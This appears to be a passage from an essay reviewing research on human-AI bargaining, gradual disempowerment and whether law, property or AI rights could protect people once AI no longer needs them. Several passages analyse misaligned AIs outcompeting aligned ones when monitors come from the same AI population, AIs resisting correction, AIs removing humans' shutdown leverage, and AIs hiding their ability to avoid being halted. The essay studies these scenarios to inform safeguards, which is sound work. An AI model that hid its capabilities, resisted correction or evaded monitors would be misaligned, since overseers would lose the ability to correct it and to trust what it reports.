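Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other. The economics writer Noah Smith, for example, argues that most people may still have well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world where energy can always be turned into more computing, because it might then be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI.

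Mohseni's argument depends on the difference between what people had before AI (their baseline) and what they would get if bargaining failed (their disagreement point). Suppose a fishing village earns 100 a year, and a company arrives that could pollute the bay and cut the village's earnings to 40. Bargaining protects only the 40, so the village will now accept any deal worth more than that. A deal worth 60 would be peaceful, and both sides would prefer it to no deal, but the village would be worse off than if the company had never come.

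In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes resources more productive in people's hands, so people can match their old standard of living with a smaller share. AI in turn is fully productive only if people get enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Its independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without them. If AI doesn't care about people at all, exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if:

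independence < 1 − the larger of (share that sustains people's work, share that restores their old standard of living)

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. If sustaining their labour and institutions takes a fifth, people need the larger share, 0.2, and exchange is enough only while AI's independence is below 0.8.

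Suppose an AI produces 100 with all the resources and full productivity. If it gives people a fifth of the resources, it keeps 80. An AI that could produce 70 alone would gain from this deal, or from any other that gave people at least a fifth but less than 30%. If it gave them less than a fifth, it would lose their help and produce less than 70. An AI that could produce 90 alone would lose by giving them a fifth.

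This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If its capability doubles, it gets 160 with people's help and 140 without it, so the deal is as attractive as before. Exchange ends when AI no longer needs people, which Mohseni assumes will happen as AI learns to do all human work and robots take over chipmaking. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, AI might never become independent enough to end the exchange.

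The condition shows that a good deal exists, but people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people only the share of resources that keeps them working, or the share that stops them from walking away if that is larger. In the example, keeping them working takes a fifth of the resources, twice what they need to be as well off as before AI. If it took only a twentieth, their welfare would fall from 0.63 before AI to 0.39 on the scale Mohseni uses, as long as a failed deal would leave them even worse off. Workers who need fewer resources to keep working do worse in this kind of bargain, even though AI still needs them.

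People's leverage is what they can withhold from AI, or the losses they can impose on it, if bargaining fails. They might threaten to cut off power to its data centres. Once AI is fully independent, this threat keeps people above their old standard of living only if AI would lose a larger share of its output than the share people need, which is a tenth in the example. Being able to destroy 20 out of 100 would be enough, but it would stop being enough if output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 20. A fully independent AI would also be better off without people, so it would have a reason to remove the threat.

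Without either kind of leverage, people depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this as the weight the AI puts on their welfare, with the rest on its own goal. In the example, an AI that can produce 10 units of its goal from all the resources must put a weight of at least 0.61 on people's welfare, and one that can produce 1,000 must put at least 0.99. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 if an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI than to people. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's, a much lower weight could be enough.

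### Rival AIs and unequal people

Mohseni finds that competition between AIs helps people, up to a point, by giving them more than one possible partner. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, they push the human share up until the winner gains nothing from winning, so people can't get more than their cooperation is worth to an AI. At an independence of 0.7, people can get 30% of the resources. At 0.95 they can get at most 5%, which is less than the 10% they need.

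Rivalry also affects which AIs spread. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of the resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned AIs will then spread unless they lose at least 20% to penalties on average. If monitors catch half of them and take 30% of their resources, the average penalty is only 15%. Taking 80% would raise the average to 40% and stop them from spreading. Mohseni counts any such loss as a penalty, including customers leaving or a developer retiring the model.

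If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. With an average penalty that starts at 40%, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.

The hope that a tenth of the AIs would protect people faces a serious problem if the monitors come from the same AI population. If only a tenth of the monitors are honest, the average penalty can't exceed 10% of an offender's resources, even if the honest ones catch every offender they monitor and take everything it has. The aligned AIs could then keep up with the others only by leaving people less than a tenth of the resources. Monitors from outside the AI population would avoid this problem.

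A single generous AI doesn't solve this problem either. If several AIs care about people to different degrees, each would rather let another support them, so the one that cares most does so first and then grows more slowly than the rest. Mohseni shows that if any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that restores their old standard of living. This conflicts with a suggestion by Goldstein and two colleagues that one well-aligned AI might be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison leaves out this kind of selection, although developers could counteract that selection by choosing which models to copy.

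People also differ in how much leverage they have. If AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal. A group does better if it controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small elite with this kind of control stays above its old standard of living until AI is nearly independent, even if AI isn't aligned at all. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay above theirs. After that point, people could be richer on average than before even though most were poorer, and whether the elite shared its gains would depend on how much it cared about the rest.

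### Losing influence without a takeover

Mohseni mostly treats people and AI as two sides in a negotiation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and that reason disappears as AI takes over human work.

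In the economy, people lose their wages first. They then lose their part in decisions, because firms that wait for human approval are slower than firms that don't. Customers still influence what companies make, but only in proportion to their money. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to, and ideas can spread even if they are bad for people. In the past, a culture that left its members unable to work tended to fail, but such a culture might survive if machines did the work.

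The state may be the most worrying case. Dean Ball describes the problem in the first essay on a blog that his Strategic Futures team at OpenAI launched in September 2026, though he presents the essay as his own view and not the company's. Governments have always needed a great many people to cooperate, including soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run their offices, and workers to fund it all through taxes. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI could do most of the officials' work, and taxes on data centres could replace taxes on wages. Ball concludes that power may then no longer need "a society-wide bargain". Elections could continue but matter less and less.

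*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares the danger to that in states funded by oil rather than by their citizens' work. Governments that can fund themselves without their people have less reason to look after them, so the paper recommends passing the tax before governments lose that incentive. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of oil states, including Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are fairly well off by world standards but have little say in politics, which may be a closer parallel. Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish between people losing influence relative to AI, which could happen even if they were very wealthy, and people becoming unable to meet their basic needs.

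These changes can reinforce one another. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying, new laws can let it automate more, and its media can make this seem normal. David Duvenaud, one of the six authors, discussed the argument with Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview. The interview's introduction stresses that people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". An obedient AI still serves whichever company or ministry gives it orders.

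*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up, says readers often mistake gradual disempowerment for just another multipolar scenario. The two overlap, but "multipolar" describes how power is divided among actors, while gradual disempowerment is about whether any of those actors still has a reason to serve people.

### Would people see it coming?

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls the argument that people would lose power to AIs one of the smarter ones its author has seen, but is "very far from convinced". It argues that one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. AIs in China and America similarly seem unlikely to unite against people. The post therefore predicts "checks and balances forever", with cheap AI and many human owners.

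Competition among AIs is a good reply to anyone who predicts a worldwide conspiracy of AIs, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on one. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, though nobody organised farmers to replace them. Most individuals are safe today partly because their society needs people like them. That protection could weaken for everyone at once, even if AIs compete fiercely.

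A longer reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, they could multiply until those wages barely cover their computing costs, or governments could tax them heavily. Suppose AIs earned 60% of all income and paid half of it in tax. People would still have 70% if governments passed the tax revenue on to them. As long as people have the money, AI companies have to make what people want to buy.

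The reply accepts that ordinary citizens could lose a lot of power. It doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose theirs if their AIs were aligned, because they could ask a truthful AI what was happening and are few enough to coordinate. It guesses that everyone losing power despite alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This seems persuasive about the leaders, but it doesn't do much to reassure the woman considering a memory implant, since she isn't one of them.

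Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios describe people moving towards disaster without resisting. People react to what they expect, as when a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank. If workers believe AI will make them unnecessary, they may strike, organise or vote for restrictions years before it does. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from AI itself.

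A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so protest could be effective early on and nearly useless later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a slow process will be easier to understand and fix as it unfolds, with AI's help. That would be true if people kept their leverage while they learned, but the process consists largely of people losing that leverage.

The reply also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern much better. If so, how much work and decision-making people keep is a poor measure of how well they are doing. A better measure is whether they could still change the arrangement if it stopped serving them.

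### Could law and property protect people?

The most optimistic answer is that people don't need to be useful as long as they own property and the law protects it. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). According to Mohseni, Hanson thinks a law that all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on the income from their property, as retirees do now. Retirees don't need young workers to love them, because the same laws protect both groups' property.

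But young workers expect to grow old, and they can't easily rewrite the law to exclude pensioners without threatening their own savings. AIs might find it easier to write a law that protected one another's property but not people's. Mohseni's main objection is that if another AI enforces the law, people depend on how much that AI cares about them, and if the law is a constraint built into every AI, it is itself a form of alignment.

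In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs a stake in the system by letting them make contracts and own property. An AI that can't own anything has little to lose by attacking people, but one that can trade with them year after year risks losing the profits. Suppose trade is worth 5 a year to an AI over ten years, and seizing people's property would give it 30 once. The AI does better to keep trading, which gives it 50 in total. If it comes to need people less and trade is worth only 2 a year, it would get 20 from trading and do better by seizing the property. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which they accept "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could therefore be useful for years without solving the long-term problem.

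*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a related arrangement in which AIs operate through corporations owned by people. It answers the objection that AIs could then control much of the economy by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Ball's essay casts doubt on this reply, because voting could continue after governments stopped depending on voters. Human ownership may be a stronger protection, although an AI with its own goals might not run the corporation for the owners' benefit.

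Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Slave owners had reasons to control their slaves that they didn't have to control strangers. An AI that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave people alone, especially if its goal was limited, since satisfying them would take few resources.

Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they have if AI could get what it wanted without taking it from them. But AI could harm people unintentionally by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A family that spends half its income on food and fuel couldn't buy what it needs if both prices tripled. Growth would make it cheap to protect people from this, but an AI that was indifferent to them would have no reason to spend even a thousandth of its income on it. An AI that cared slightly might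 well do so, which makes a rich future much safer if AIs care a little than if they don't care at all.

Ball takes his account of law from James Madison, who warned that "parchment barriers" wouldn't stop people from abusing power. The American founders therefore set ambitious people and institutions against one another. Ball wants a similar balance for AI, in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. But he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a malicious individual shouldn't be able to harm thousands of people easily. This puts him somewhat closer to central control than Naam, who stresses the benefits of wide access. Ball still wants individuals to have broad control over the AI they use.

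A balance between powerful groups doesn't automatically give everyone else power. Five AI companies, for example, could hold one another in check without needing the public. To have any power, ordinary people would have to control something that affects the balance, such as a share of the computing power or a court that could shut down a data centre.

### Less leverage and more pressure to accept an upgrade

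The woman offered a memory implant wants it partly to keep up with her colleagues. If AI did all the work, she would have no promotion to compete for, and that pressure would disappear. But her income would then come from investments or from an allowance paid by a government or company, and whoever paid an allowance could set conditions on it. If the payer required an implant that would do her harm worth 20, she would accept it to keep an allowance worth 100.

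Competition could still be intense on the way there. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against AIs acting alone. Such a team might win because it is faster or more capable, even if its work no longer reflects what people value. A lawyer who reads every document before signing it might lose clients to one who signs whatever her AI drafts. An implant connecting the second lawyer more closely to her AI could make her even faster, and the easiest way to gain speed might be to leave out her own judgement.

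People might keep some leverage by enhancing themselves to do things that AI still can't, which would make AI less independent of them. But Mohseni's result about identical suppliers applies to enhanced workers too. If a million people had the same implant, they would undercut one another, and most of the gain would go to whoever bought their work. The implant would protect their bargaining position only while it was rare, or if they bargained together.

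The implant could even weaken her bargaining position. Suppose she can earn 100 before the implant and 130 with it, but only 60 if the maker stops supporting it, because she has lost her old habits of memory and would need more surgery. Once she has it, her disagreement point is only 60, so the maker can charge her up to 70 for support. She would pay, and end up with about 60 instead of her original 100. A fixed-price support contract would protect her, provided she signed it before the operation and a court would enforce it. Having several makers would help only if a rival could take over the support.

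A person who lost leverage could also lose access to honest advice. If she had money, she could pay an adviser a fee that stayed the same whatever she decided. Otherwise she might depend on free advisers whose owners gained from her choice. Competition between biased advisers could still help if one of them had a reason to warn her, as a health insurer does when it has to pay for complications. But no insurer would have that reason if nobody owed her treatment.

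Even people who could get honest advice might stop asking for it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical world of about 20 leading AI companies in which most customers gradually come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks. A few companies still sell truthful AIs, but most people dismiss those AIs' warnings as attacks on their way of life. The honest AIs would therefore have very little influence, even though people would have many AIs to choose from.

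Enforcing a limit on AI would be harder still, because the more effective oversight is, the more reason an AI has to resist it. Mohseni shows this for people who value the ability to correct AI as much as everything else they consume. Suppose the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and is fully achieving its goal. If people with full control would correct it 10% of the time, it will accept their control only if it puts a weight of at least 0.17 on their welfare. If they would correct it 90% of the time, the minimum rises to 0.64. This answers part of Barnett's case, since people who want to stay in charge are harder to satisfy than people who want only food and comfort.

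A rule to halt any AI above a certain level of ability has a similar problem. If continuing is worth 100 to an AI and tests have a 30% chance of exposing a deception, it gains by hiding its ability whenever it gives up less than 70 to do so. Aligned AIs would have this incentive too if they valued continuing, so people couldn't treat the deception as proof of bad intentions. Mohseni recommends that decisions to halt AI not depend on ability alone.

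He also recommends that, while people can still stop the transition, they set up commitments that bind future AIs, since this is another case of the commitment problem. People could more easily win a limit on forced upgrades from companies that still needed them as workers and customers. Ball suggests that when an AI's high-stakes actions affect a bystander's body or property, those actions should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. If an AI misread the woman's brain scan, she would then know whom to sue, but she would still need a court willing to hear her case and able to make the defendant pay.
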